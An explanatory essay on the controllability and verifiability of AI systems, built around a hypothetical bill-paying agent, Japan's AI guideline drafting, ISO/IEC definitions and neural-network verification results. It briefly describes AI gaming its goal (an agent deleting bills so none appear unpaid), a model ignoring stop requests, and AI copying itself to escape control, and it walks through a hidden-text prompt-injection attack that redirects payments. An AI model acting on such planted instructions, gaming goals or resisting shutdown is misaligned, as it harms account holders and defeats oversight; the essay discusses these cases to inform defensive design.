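# Controllability and verifiability of AI systems, and whether informing users of risks can replace technical control

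## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Regulators, standards bodies and developers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be controllable and verifiable. Controllability means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how a system functions, for example by stopping it. This is close to the definition in the international standards. Verifiability means that someone can check a system, or a claim about it, against evidence. Both are hard to achieve in full when a system learns from data, because nobody has written out the rules it follows. It is easier for developers to tell users that the system may go wrong and ask them to take care. The question of how far such advice can replace control arose in product safety law long before AI, and AI developers now face it every time they give a system the power to act.

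### An agent that pays bills

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. This agent reads a customer's email, finds the bills and pays them. A bank offers it to its account holders, and one of them, who shares her account with her husband, switches it on. The software company is the provider, which supplies the system. The bank is the deployer, which puts it to use, and the account holder is the user, who operates it. Her husband, who did not choose to use the agent but whose money is also at stake, is a third party.

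A stranger sends her what looks like an advertisement. It also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to transfer €900 to a certain account. The agent receives both its user's instructions and the stranger's as text, and may act on either. This is called prompt injection, where someone hides text in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow their instructions.

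A hazard is a possible source of harm. Here the hazard is an agent that can spend money and also reads mail from anyone. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so here it depends on how often attackers try, how often the agent obeys them and how much it can spend.

The provider can reduce that risk with a technical control, a measure built into the system or its surroundings that prevents or limits harm whether or not the user follows advice. A cap of €200 on each payment makes a successful attack less costly but no less likely. If the agent can pay only accounts the user has listed, most attacks fail. The provider could also remove the agent's ability to pay, which would eliminate the hazard but also most of the reason to buy the product.

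The provider can instead rely on risk information, which is any warning, instruction or disclosure that tells people about a risk and leaves them to decide how to respond. A line on the set-up screen might warn customers that the agent makes mistakes and that they should check their statements. The account holder may check every evening or never, and her husband has not seen the screen. Some measures fall between risk information and technical control. Making the agent wait for the account holder to approve a payment is a technical control, but its value depends on whether she reads the payment details first.

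Even with the cap and the list, a dishonest tradesman who is already on the list can send a false bill for €180, and the agent will pay it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. It becomes an acceptable risk when someone entitled to decide has judged it tolerable. Testers can estimate how often false bills get through, but the bank cannot learn from a test how much loss the convenience is worth or who should bear it.

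The false bill also shows the difference between verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification rules out payments above €200, testers can feed the agent thousands of larger bills and count how many it pays. Validation means checking that the system does what is needed in real use, which here means paying honest bills and no others. An agent that pays the tradesman's false bill passes verification but fails validation.

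### From "ensure" to "pay attention"

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put both properties on the international agenda years before anyone could have sold such an agent. At a meeting of G7 information and communications ministers in April 2016, its minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed joint work on guidelines for AI research and development. The other countries agreed, as Tsuchiya (2018) recounted at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations meeting on the information society. The ministry's handout for the ministers, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, listed eight principles. One was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", and another concerned the ability to explain and verify how such a system behaves.

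The ministry set up the Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) in October 2016 to turn the list into a text. Its members included professors of law and engineering and executives from Fujitsu, Google, IBM Japan and Microsoft Japan. Its secretariat had an outline ready by 15 December, 総務省's *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* (2016), roughly "points at issue in preparing a draft for international discussion". Two weeks later it put a revised version out for public comment with a summary, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議's *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点（要旨）* (2016).

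In that summary, the secretariat proposed that developers "ensure" (確保) controllability. If loss of control was likely, or if its likelihood was uncertain, they should first experiment on the AI in a closed space such as a laboratory, with no connection to outside networks, and assess the risk before the public used it. They should also make sure that humans, or other AI that people can trust, could supervise the AI effectively and respond by stopping, disconnecting or repairing it. They should verify and validate controllability beforehand.

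The secretariat put verifiability under the heading of transparency. Its proposal concerned AI that could endanger life or important rights, or that people would use for major decisions about individuals. Developers should ensure that the inputs, outputs and communications of such AI were verifiable. They need only make an effort, within reasonable technical and economic limits, to make its judgements verifiable, including its inference mechanism and its history of learning from data. The secretariat's stated reason was that observers had described decision-making in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as a black box. The same distinction applies to the payments agent. A bank can log every email the agent reads and every payment order it sends, but it is much harder to establish why the agent took a stranger's sentence for an instruction.

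None of this was binding. The secretariat phrased the items as suggestions, most of them ending in words that mean "how about providing that". Its wording also varied in strength. On 15 December it asked whether closed-space experiments and effective supervision might be "called for", and by 28 December it was suggesting that developers "should" ensure them.

Seven months later, the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) used a different verb, stating that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". The Conference toward AI Network Society wrote the draft for the G7 and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). It also asked developers to pay attention to verifiability, which still came under transparency but now covered only inputs and outputs. Communications were dropped, and developers were asked to pay attention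 to the explainability of judgements instead of trying to make them verifiable. A footnote adds that the principle does not oblige developers to disclose algorithms, source code or learning data.

The Conference defined AI, developers and users in a separate section, but it did not define controllability or verifiability. Readers have to infer what controllability means from the comment beneath the principle. In that comment, the Conference encouraged developers to "make efforts" to conduct verification and validation in advance to assess the risks to controllability. It explained verification as confirming formal consistency and validation as confirming substantial validity, a distinction the false bill illustrates. It gave reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal but defeats the developer's intent, as one example of what to look for. A payments agent told to leave no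 unpaid bill in the inbox would be reward hacking if it deleted the bills.

The comment still lists closed-space experiments as "one of the conceivable methods" of assessing risk. Developers should also pay attention to whether supervision (monitoring, warnings) and countermeasures (shutdown, cutting the system off from networks, repair) are effective, "to the extent possible in light of the characteristics of the technologies". That qualification doesn't apply to advance testing, which is softened instead by the words "encouraged" and "efforts". Under the draft, the software company could therefore say that its stop button works only until the money has left the account, but it could not excuse a failure to test by pointing to the nature of language models, since anyone can send a test agent hostile emails in a sandbox.

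Of two neighbouring principles, security fits the payments agent better than safety does. Under the Conference's security principle, a system's reliability includes not being steered by unauthorised third parties. Prompt injection breaches that condition, although the draft predates the term. The safety principle contains the draft's clearest account of technical control, separating intrinsic safety, such as reducing the kinetic energy of a robot's moving parts, from functional safety, such as automatic braking. But it covers only harm "through actuators or other devices", and a fraudulent bank transfer fits that wording poorly.

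Two separate principles cover informing users. Under user assistance, the Conference recommended interfaces that give users timely help with their decisions, and functions that offer them choices, such as default settings and emergency warnings. Developers should also inform users appropriately because a system's outputs may change as it learns. Under accountability, developers should explain their systems' technical characteristics to users and others, and hear their views. The Conference grouped these two principles under improving acceptance by users, and placed controllability, transparency, safety and security in a different group, on mitigating risks. This grouping is only suggestive, because the ministry told one commenter that the order of the principles did not rank values. Warnings also appear in both groups, as help for users and as a means of supervision.

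The Conference intended the text as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law" and wrote in its preface that it would be wrong to treat it as a step towards regulation. The excerpt that Tsuchiya showed from the G7 ministers' declaration, made in Turin in September 2017, mentions a shared vision of human-centric AI and further exchange among stakeholders. In Japan, guidelines for AI users followed in August 2019. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave the reason that AI can keep changing while people use it, so users as well as developers have things to attend to. In April 2024, the communications and economy ministries jointly issued guidelines for businesses that replaced both earlier sets, according to the timeline by 飯野 (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, and the text of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

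### What the public comments changed

The ministry held a public consultation between the outline and the draft, from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017 (総務省, *意見募集要領*, 2016). A second round followed on the draft of the Conference's annual report. The ministry's answers to both were annexed to the finished report (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, *報告書2017*, 2017) and account for much of the softening.

Commenters in the first round complained that the outline left AI undefined. One argued that without a definition, developers of ordinary software could not know whether the guidelines covered them and might hold back. The ministry (総務省) replied in *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方* that it had avoided a definition because researchers had not agreed on one. It then defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use, by learning or other means. Another commenter asked whether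 a deep-learning system counts as transparent if its researchers understand what they fed in and how they trained it. The ministry answered with a somewhat different test, under which developers have heeded the principle if they can verify the inputs and outputs, can explain the resulting judgements, and are ready to account for them to users in good time.

In the second round, one respondent wrote that the name of the controllability principle did not match its content and that "principle of risk assessment" would be more accurate. The ministry (総務省) disagreed in *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. It replied that assessment was only the first half, with supervision and countermeasures following from it, and that developers should assess risks under the security and safety principles too. In response to someone who wanted a ban on self-replicating AI, the ministry added that the comment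 on controllability also took into account the risk of AI copying itself and escaping control. These two replies come closer to a definition of controllability than anything in the draft, but they describe what developers should do about it and don't explain how to recognise a system that has it.

Complaints about burden had more effect. One commenter objected that nobody can ensure controllability, security or safety for a single piece of AI software, and that the outline would overburden its developers. The ministry applied the principles to the whole AI system instead, which for the payments agent means the language model and the software around it, including any cap or list of payees. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, warned that pressing developers for information and promoting third-party certification might discourage them and impede innovation. Others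 raised similar objections to certification, which the secretariat had suggested along with lighter liability for users who relied on it, and the ministry deleted the item. It also rejected a request to publish examples that would satisfy each principle, saying that technologies and uses differ too much, and left recommended models to standards bodies.

Commenters in the second round wanted artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-like abilities, left out of the guidelines to protect freedom of research. The ministry kept a definition that could cover it, because experts disagreed about when it might arrive, but promised further discussion. Researchers also asked whether they could be exempt from the principles on privacy, user assistance and accountability if test subjects consented. The ministry partly agreed. A developer who has explained the experiment properly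 and obtained consent may limit the assistance and information those subjects receive, and still count as heeding the principles towards them. This would not cover the husband in the payments example, because nobody has asked for his consent.

The sharpest objection in the first round of comments was that it was unclear whether an AI can be stopped safely at all, so the principle of controllability was hardly practicable. The commenter wanted the Conference to start from the limits of control and draw up a principle by which society could accept the remaining risk. The ministry did not adopt the proposal, but it did not dispute the premise either. It replied that the principles set no fixed standard for developers to comply with. Developers should attend to controllability as far as their technology allows, the ministry said, and then explain how they have done so, including where control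 stops and how far it falls short. On that reading, the software company should tell its customers honestly that a stranger's email may still cause the agent to move their money. The reply does not settle who may then decide that the agent can keep making payments.

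## What controllability means

The Conference toward AI Network Society did not define controllability. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together, later defined it in their vocabulary of AI terms, ISO/IEC (2022). Their technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), builds on that definition and serves mainly as guidance for people who design and use AI systems.

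### The definition and its two conditions

In the specification, controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in how the system functions. A system can achieve this by both representing its states to the controller well enough to be controlled and accepting and executing the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

The agent that reads a bank customer's email and pays her bills could meet the first condition by showing her each payment it is about to make and the email that prompted it. To meet the second, it needs a working stop command. She needs both, because without the stop command she could see a wrong payment coming but not prevent it, and without the payment information she would not know when to stop the agent.

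According to ISO/IEC, the controller can be an "authorized human or another external agent", but an AI system does not control itself. A controllable system therefore has two parts, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. In the payments example, these could be the language model and a small program that rejects any payment above €200. Under this definition, the program would count as a controller even if no human were watching the system.

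According to ISO/IEC, controllability "can be important" where the techniques behind a system cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. For example, a bank that cannot prove in advance that its agent will never obey a stranger wants to be able to stop the agent if it does. The specification also calls controllability important at every level of automation. But it is difficult to apply to the systems with the strongest case for outside control, because their states are the hardest to list. Nobody can work out beforehand everything a deep-learning model may output, so there can always be states that its designers never identified.

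The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which advertisers tend to conflate. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. An automated system only has to work without human intervention under specified conditions. The payments agent is automated, and because it operates under outside constraints, the vocabulary also calls it heteronomous.

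### States, control points and handovers

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. The payments agent might be idle, reading mail, preparing a payment, waiting for approval, sending money or halted. ISO/IEC recommends that every state mean something to the business, last long enough for testers to examine it, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar means, and be reachable through defined operations. The most useful state to list would be following a stranger's instructions, but that state is hard to define in a way that meets the recommendations, because an agent obeying a hidden instruction looks from outside like an agent paying a bill.

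A safe state neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. A system can fail without entering an unsafe state. In the specification's example, a credit-scoring system does this when it wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. A system can also be in an unsafe state while working as specified, as the payments agent is when it pays the tradesman's false bill.

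If the rule about uncertainty is applied literally, an agent that reads mail from anyone has hardly any safe state except being halted. An operator who wants the agent to pay bills has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and the definition does not help with that decision.

The "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the phrase. ISO/IEC lists interrupted communication, faults in the system, limited resources and security among the possible causes. An agent that is sending money to a fraudster is in an unsafe state, but it is not out of control if its stop command still works. If the customer's phone has no signal and her stop command never arrives, the agent is out of control, even if it is paying her real gas bill.

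A control point is the part of a system's interface where a controller can apply a control, such as a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The stop command, the payment cap and the list of approved payees are control points. A span of control is the subset of control points that serves a specific purpose. To stop a fraud, the customer might use the stop command and the payee list, while the bank could also withdraw the agent's access to the account. Her husband has no control points. ISO/IEC also accepts control through functions not built for that purpose, so the customer could move her money into a savings account that the agent cannot reach.

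The effect of a control point depends on what it is connected to. ISO/IEC distinguishes a sufficient condition for a change of state, which brings the change about by itself, from a necessary one, which must hold but does not guarantee the change. If pressing "stop" makes the bank's server refuse the agent's orders, pressing it is sufficient. If it only adds the word "stop" to the text the language model reads, the model may carry on, because it reads the stranger's instruction as text too. The specification allows a system that fails to reach the intended state to return to its original state, which for this agent is paying bills, and either try again or stay there.

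In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer does not itself apply any control, so if the bank's fraud desk takes over the stop command overnight, it has not yet stopped anything. Either side may be uncertain during the transfer, since the agent may be halfway through a payment and the clerk may not know which payments the customer wanted. ISO/IEC therefore asks designers to plan transfers carefully and, ideally, to keep them within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity.

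The cost of control covers the resources a controller spends and the effects on everything outside the system. If the customer halts the agent on the last day of the month, her rent may go unpaid. Some side effects are also irreversible, which the specification warns about in manufacturing and materials processing. A transfer to a fraudster can be irreversible too. Under the specification, control is effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span and has acceptable side effects. Testers can check the first two conditions, but somebody has to judge whether the side effects are acceptable.

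### Two older meanings in engineering

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has a much stricter notion of controllability, which engineers associate with Rudolf Kálmán. It describes a linear system step by step with the equation

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Here x(k) is a list of n numbers that gives the system's state at step k, and u(k) is the input the operator chooses. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, and B determines how the input affects it. The system is controllable if the operator can use inputs to move it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.

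Computing the rank of one matrix tests whether the operator can reach every state. Starting from zero, the system is at Bu(0) after one step and ABu(0) + Bu(1) after two. After n steps, its state is a combination of the columns of B, AB and so on up to A^(n-1)B. The operator can therefore reach every state only if n of those columns are linearly independent, which means that the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n-1)B] must have rank n.

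Consider two rooms heated by a single knob. Let the two numbers in x be each room's temperature in degrees above the outdoor temperature. Each hour, both rooms keep half of their warmth, and the knob adds the same number of degrees to both. Then:

- A has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and B is the column (1, 1).
- AB is the column (0.5, 0.5), which is just half of B.
- The matrix [B, AB] therefore has rank 1 when full rank would be 2, and the system is not controllable.

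From a cold start, the operator can bring both rooms to 20 degrees but can never have one at 20 and the other at 18. Any difference between the rooms halves every hour, however the operator sets the knob.

Suppose a builder insulates the second room so that it keeps 0.8 of its warmth. AB becomes (0.5, 0.8), the rank rises to 2 and the system becomes controllable. Inputs of about −6.7 and then 23.3 bring the rooms to 20 and 18 degrees after two hours. The first input must cool both rooms, so an ordinary heater still could not reach these temperatures. The rank test assumes that the operator can apply any input, however large and of either sign, which real equipment rarely allows.

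The ISO/IEC definition is looser than Kálmán's because it does not require that a controller be able to bring about every possible state. Stakeholders choose a finite set of acceptable target states, and in an emergency, being halted may be the only one that matters. It is more demanding in another way, because it includes observability, the ability to work out a system's internal state from its outputs, which control theory treats separately. A system can pass Kálmán's test while its operator does not know what state it is in. The test also requires A and B, which nobody can write down for a language model that reads email, so it is of no direct use for the payments agent. The two rooms still show that having a control does not guarantee being able to reach the desired state.

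Car makers use a third meaning. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, treats controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Engineers rate the risk of a hazardous event by its severity, exposure to it and its controllability. The controllability classes reflect how likely a driver is to intervene successfully, and run from C0, for events that drivers can generally control, to C3, for events that are difficult or impossible to control. A sudden increase in radio volume would be near C0, and steering that locks at motorway speed would be near C3.

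Controllability in this sense depends on whether people can avoid the harm, so the rating reflects human reactions and traffic as well as the machine. A hazard can still be C3 when the brake pedal always works, if the crash comes before a driver could press it. The two ISO/IEC conditions don't cover how fast the controller is or whether the controller is paying attention.

A driverless vehicle has no driver whose reactions can be rated, so Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work at the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, propose rating the vehicle's "transferability" instead. This is its ability to move safely from the main driving system to a fallback and reach a state of minimal risk within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly the time between a fault and the dangerous event it can cause. A developer would record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start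 the fallback and reach that state, and how often it succeeds. The vehicle would receive a class from T0 (best) to T3 based on the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate, so a few successful tests would not be enough for a good class.

They also compare the class that a design promises with the class that the evidence supports in a particular setting. A truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder may only be able to stop in its lane when the shoulder is blocked. If the evidence falls one class short, the developer should qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck away from such places. A gap of two or more classes invalidates the claim for those conditions. These are proposals to supplement the standard, and the thresholds between classes would still depend on the type of vehicle, the conditions and the stakeholders' risk tolerance. The payments agent could have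 a similar gap if its stop command worked on the provider's test server but took half a minute on a customer's phone.

Shinde and colleagues pair transferability with predictability, which is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must respond. Pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose the technology, are therefore partly responsible for avoiding harm.

### Oversight, corrigibility and good behaviour

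Several neighbouring terms describe something other than controllability, and a system can have one without the others.

Another ISO/IEC standard, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), defines user controllability as the degree to which a user can intervene in a running AI system in time. Unlike the specification's definition, this one is a matter of degree and includes time. The quality model treats user controllability as an aspect of usability, so it emphasizes the interface. A stop command seven menus deep might satisfy the specification but score badly under the quality model. The quality model also includes intervenability, the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard. This depends mainly on whether the operator can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. The payments agent could have good intervenability for a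 bank's fraud desk but poor user controllability for the customer.

The same document lists transparency separately, as the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. A provider who tells customers about all of the agent's weaknesses makes the agent more transparent, but this improves user controllability only if customers can act on the information.

Human oversight is the arrangement of people, authority and tools that lets someone supervise a system and act on what they see. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which staff cannot provide if the system accepts no instructions. Controllability is not enough by itself, because a bank could build an excellent stop command and still assign nobody to use it.

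Some researchers use "controllability" to cover nearly all of oversight. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), "human controllability" requires that people can direct, oversee, intervene in and override an AI system. Operators must understand the situation and have the authority to make the final decision, and the concept also covers regulators and audit trails. A program that enforces a payment cap could not make the agent controllable in this sense without people in charge, although it could contribute to controllability under the ISO/IEC definition even with nobody supervising. A regulator who asks for controllable AI should specify which definition applies, because a provider could meet the narrower one with software alone.

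Corrigibility is a model's tendency to accept correction. A system can be controllable even if the model inside it is not corrigible. For example, the payments agent's language model might ignore a request to stop, but the bank's server could still block its payments at once. A system can also be out of control when its model is corrigible, as when the model would stop as soon as anyone asked but the network is down and no request can reach it. Tests of whether current models resist shutdown can therefore reveal a lot about a model without settling whether a particular product is controllable.

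Controllability is also separate from good behaviour, since an agent that has never paid a wrong bill may still have no stop command. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that training a model to follow human preferences, which researchers call alignment, does not guarantee that anyone can stop or constrain it once it is running. They define controllability as a system's ability to remain reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable and constrainable by explicit signals at runtime, while staying useful when there are no such signals. The usefulness condition rules out an agent that is easy to control only because it refuses to pay anything. They also want control to persist, so if the customer forbids payments to a certain company, the agent must still refuse them forty emails later. Their definition is stronger than the ISO/IEC one because it includes the word "reliably". The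 ISO/IEC definition covers whether the system can execute an instruction, but not how often it does.

### Whether there is time to intervene

The quality model asks for timely intervention without specifying how quick that is. A simple condition makes it more exact:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose a fraudster has got onto the list of payees, and a hidden instruction makes the agent send him 50 payments a minute. Someone notices after 90 seconds and stops the agent 30 seconds later. The stop command works and the log is accurate, but the agent has already made 100 payments in those two minutes. With a cap of €200 on each, the loss could reach €20,000.

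The result depends on how many wrong payments count as harm. At 50 payments a minute, the agent makes one every 1.2 seconds. If one wrong payment is too many, no person can meet the condition. If the household could bear ten, everything from detection to action would have to take less than about 12 seconds. Even a customer who noticed the fraud at once would fail, because stopping the agent takes 30 seconds, enough time for 25 payments.

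It can be easier to delay the harm than to make the person react faster. If the bank holds each payment for five minutes before releasing it, the customer has 300 seconds and needs only 120, so she can cancel all 100 payments. If the bank limits the agent to one payment a minute, two go out before it stops. Both measures are technical controls, and they make human intervention useful. A warning affects the customer's reaction time instead. If it makes her alert enough to notice the fraud in 45 seconds rather than 90, the agent still makes about 62 payments before it stops.

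Even a reaction time of 90 seconds assumes that the customer is watching. If she checks her account once each evening, nearly a day may pass before she notices a problem, and the five-minute hold would not help. She also bought the agent so that she would not have to watch her bills. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) starts from this tension. Designers build AI to minimise what users have to contribute, and users should not have to monitor it in detail or intervene repeatedly. The paper also discusses over-trust, meaning trust that exceeds the system's reliability. After six months of correct payments, the customer may well check less often, although a stranger can attack the agent just as easily as before. One suggested remedy is intervention itself, because people who can explore and experiment with the system, as well as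 correct it, have more occasion to reflect on how far to rely on it. That could help the customer judge when to check, but it would not bring her reaction time close to 1.2 seconds.

The first controller to act on a fast system therefore usually has to be a machine. A program that halts the agent after five payments to the same account within a minute would easily meet the condition at this speed. A human would set that limit beforehand and decide afterwards whether to restart the agent. This is still control in the ISO/IEC sense, but "a human can always stop it" would be a poor description of it.

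### A button nobody knows when to press

Suppose the bank gives every customer a stop button that works instantly but doesn't show them what the agent is doing. This meets the second ISO/IEC condition but not the first, because the agent doesn't represent its state in a way that lets the customer control it. The bank therefore cannot call the agent controllable by its customers just because the button works.

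The case becomes harder if the bank adds a log. A thousand lines of technical entries represent the agent's states to someone who can read them. The specification recommends that "qualified stakeholders" be able to observe those states, and a clerk at the fraud desk may well be qualified though the account holder is not. The agent would then be controllable by the bank but not by her. A claim that a system is controllable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can control it.

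Even an expert may not know whether to act on a clear log entry. If the log shows that the agent paid the tradesman €180, only someone who knows what work he did can tell that the bill was false. In the engineering sense that ISO/IEC adopts, controlling something means comparing its output with the expected output and correcting any difference. A person who does not know what to expect cannot do this, however good the display is. Information about risk can therefore contribute to control. If the bank tells the customer that false bills often resemble earlier ones and asks her to compare the amount with the quote, she can better judge when to stop the payment. The advice is useful because she has a button to stop it and the payment has not yet gone out.

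### A model anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable equipment can then run a copy. Whether such a model is controllable again depends on who is trying to control it.

The person who runs the copy can watch what it does, change its instructions, disconnect it from other software or switch off the computer. The copy can easily meet both ISO/IEC conditions with that person as controller. The developer has no control point on it unless the person who runs it provides one. This is compatible with the specification, which is deliberately neutral about who is in charge. It requires an "authorized" controller, but the definition does not specify who grants the authorisation. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own machine to write false bills may have a thoroughly controllable system,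 but his control over it does not protect the people who receive the bills.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a wider account of control that fits this case better, treating control as a property of the whole social and technical system around an AI. The practical ability to intervene depends on whether people can observe the relevant activity, identify its source, act with effective authority, and interrupt the relevant components while essential functions continue. The account also considers how far important functions depend on the AI. A developer whose model is running on thousands of private machines may be unable to observe or locate the copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it cannot interrupt a program. A court or regulator has more authority but may still not know where to send an order.

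Dependence on an AI system can make it difficult to control even when its operators can still switch it off. If a hundred banks built their payment services on the same downloaded model, each could switch off its own copy. But if someone found a serious flaw in the model, the banks would have to coordinate and find another way to pay people's bills in the meantime.

How a developer releases a model determines what kind of control it has later. If it keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, it can change the surrounding software, restrict what the model does or withdraw it from every customer. If it publishes the weights, it can build in safeguards beforehand, but anyone with a copy can retrain the model and may remove them. If the developer later discovers that hidden text in emails can redirect payments the model makes, it can publish a corrected version and warn everyone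 who uses the old one. A bank that uses the model then decides whether to install the correction, and its customers have to rely on that decision.

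## What verifiability means

A bank that installs a corrected model will want to know whether hidden text in an email can still redirect its customers' payments. If the provider calls the new version "verifiable", that may mean the bank has records of the agent's inputs and outputs. It may mean someone can show that the agent meets a written specification, such as never paying an account that is missing from the customer's list. Or it may mean outsiders can check the developer's claims, including the claim that the correction works. Each meaning requires different evidence, and a provider can offer one kind without the others.

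### Records of inputs and outputs

Records are the easiest of the three to supply. The Japanese draft of 2017 limited verifiability to inputs and outputs, so developers would need little more than records to meet it. For the payments agent, the bank's log of emails and payment orders should also include the time of each and the model version.

The log has to keep each email as the agent received it. If it stores only what the customer saw on her screen, the stranger's white-on-white instruction will be invisible in the log too. The agent must not be able to edit the log. A reviewer may also want to rerun the model on the same email. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the log should include the settings that fix those choices.

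If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the bank cannot tell from its log which model answered, and the provider might have switched to a cheaper one. Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a provider prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), checking a 12-layer model with internal vectors of up to 256 numbers took 41 seconds on a single processor thread. For vectors of 768 numbers, the width of the smallest version of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), the projected time is about six minutes, or half a minute with twelve threads. With such a proof, the bank could confirm that the agreed model answered, but not that the payment was right, since the correct model can also follow a stranger's instructions.

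### Proving one small property

Engineers can check a system against a specification by testing it or by proving that it meets the specification. Testing covers only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification mentions, including those nobody would think to try. Proof is routine for simple software. For example, an engineer can prove that a short program rejects every payment above €200 by reasoning about the one comparison it makes between the payment and the limit.

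Nobody wrote the rules inside a neural network, so researchers began with a narrow property called local robustness, which means that no input within a set distance of a given input changes the output. For a network f, an input x₀ and a distance ε, the claim is:

for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε, f(x) gives the same decision as f(x₀).

For an image, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel.

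A toy network that approves gas bills shows how a proof works. Let x be the difference between this month's bill and the usual one, in hundreds of euros. The network has two units. One computes max(0, x), which is positive only for bills above the usual amount, and the other computes max(0, −x), which is positive only for bills below it. The network's score is

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

and it approves the bill if the score is above zero. The usual bill scores 1. Suppose the bank wants proof that the network approves every bill within €60 of that, so x can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6.

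1. Over this range, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.6.
2. If both units could reach 0.6 together, the score would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because a bill cannot be above and below the usual amount at once.
3. Split the range at zero. For higher bills the second unit's output is 0, so the score is at least 0.4. For lower bills the first unit's output is 0 and the score is again at least 0.4. The claim therefore holds for every bill in the range.

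If the bank had asked for €120, the same search would have found a counterexample, since a bill €110 above the usual one scores −0.1. A search can also run out of time, because each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. Good verification tools compute tighter bounds and avoid most of the splitting.

### What tools could prove in 2026

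Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how thirteen of them performed on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, also called weights. The two highest-scoring tools each settled most of the problems with either a proof or a counterexample. The results below are from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

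| Network | Parameters | Claim to settle | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate holds in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Given ranges of sensor readings lead only to permitted advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
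| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels, from one to all, leave the label the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. The tool settled every claim about the largest network but could not settle more than a third of those about the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than the max(0, x) units in the gas-bill network. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that set of claims, had left out images for which it could find a counterexample, so an incorrect report of a proof would have been hard to detect.

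Developers can train a network in a way that makes such proofs easier, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Kaulen supplied the competition with image classifiers trained this way. One labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the images would keep their correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 (about 3%), labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% would keep their correct label under changes of that size. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

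The tools themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen, including 94 for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, and they can check a counterexample much more easily than a claim that none exists. They hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that other software can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a borderline input may behave differently on a real machine.

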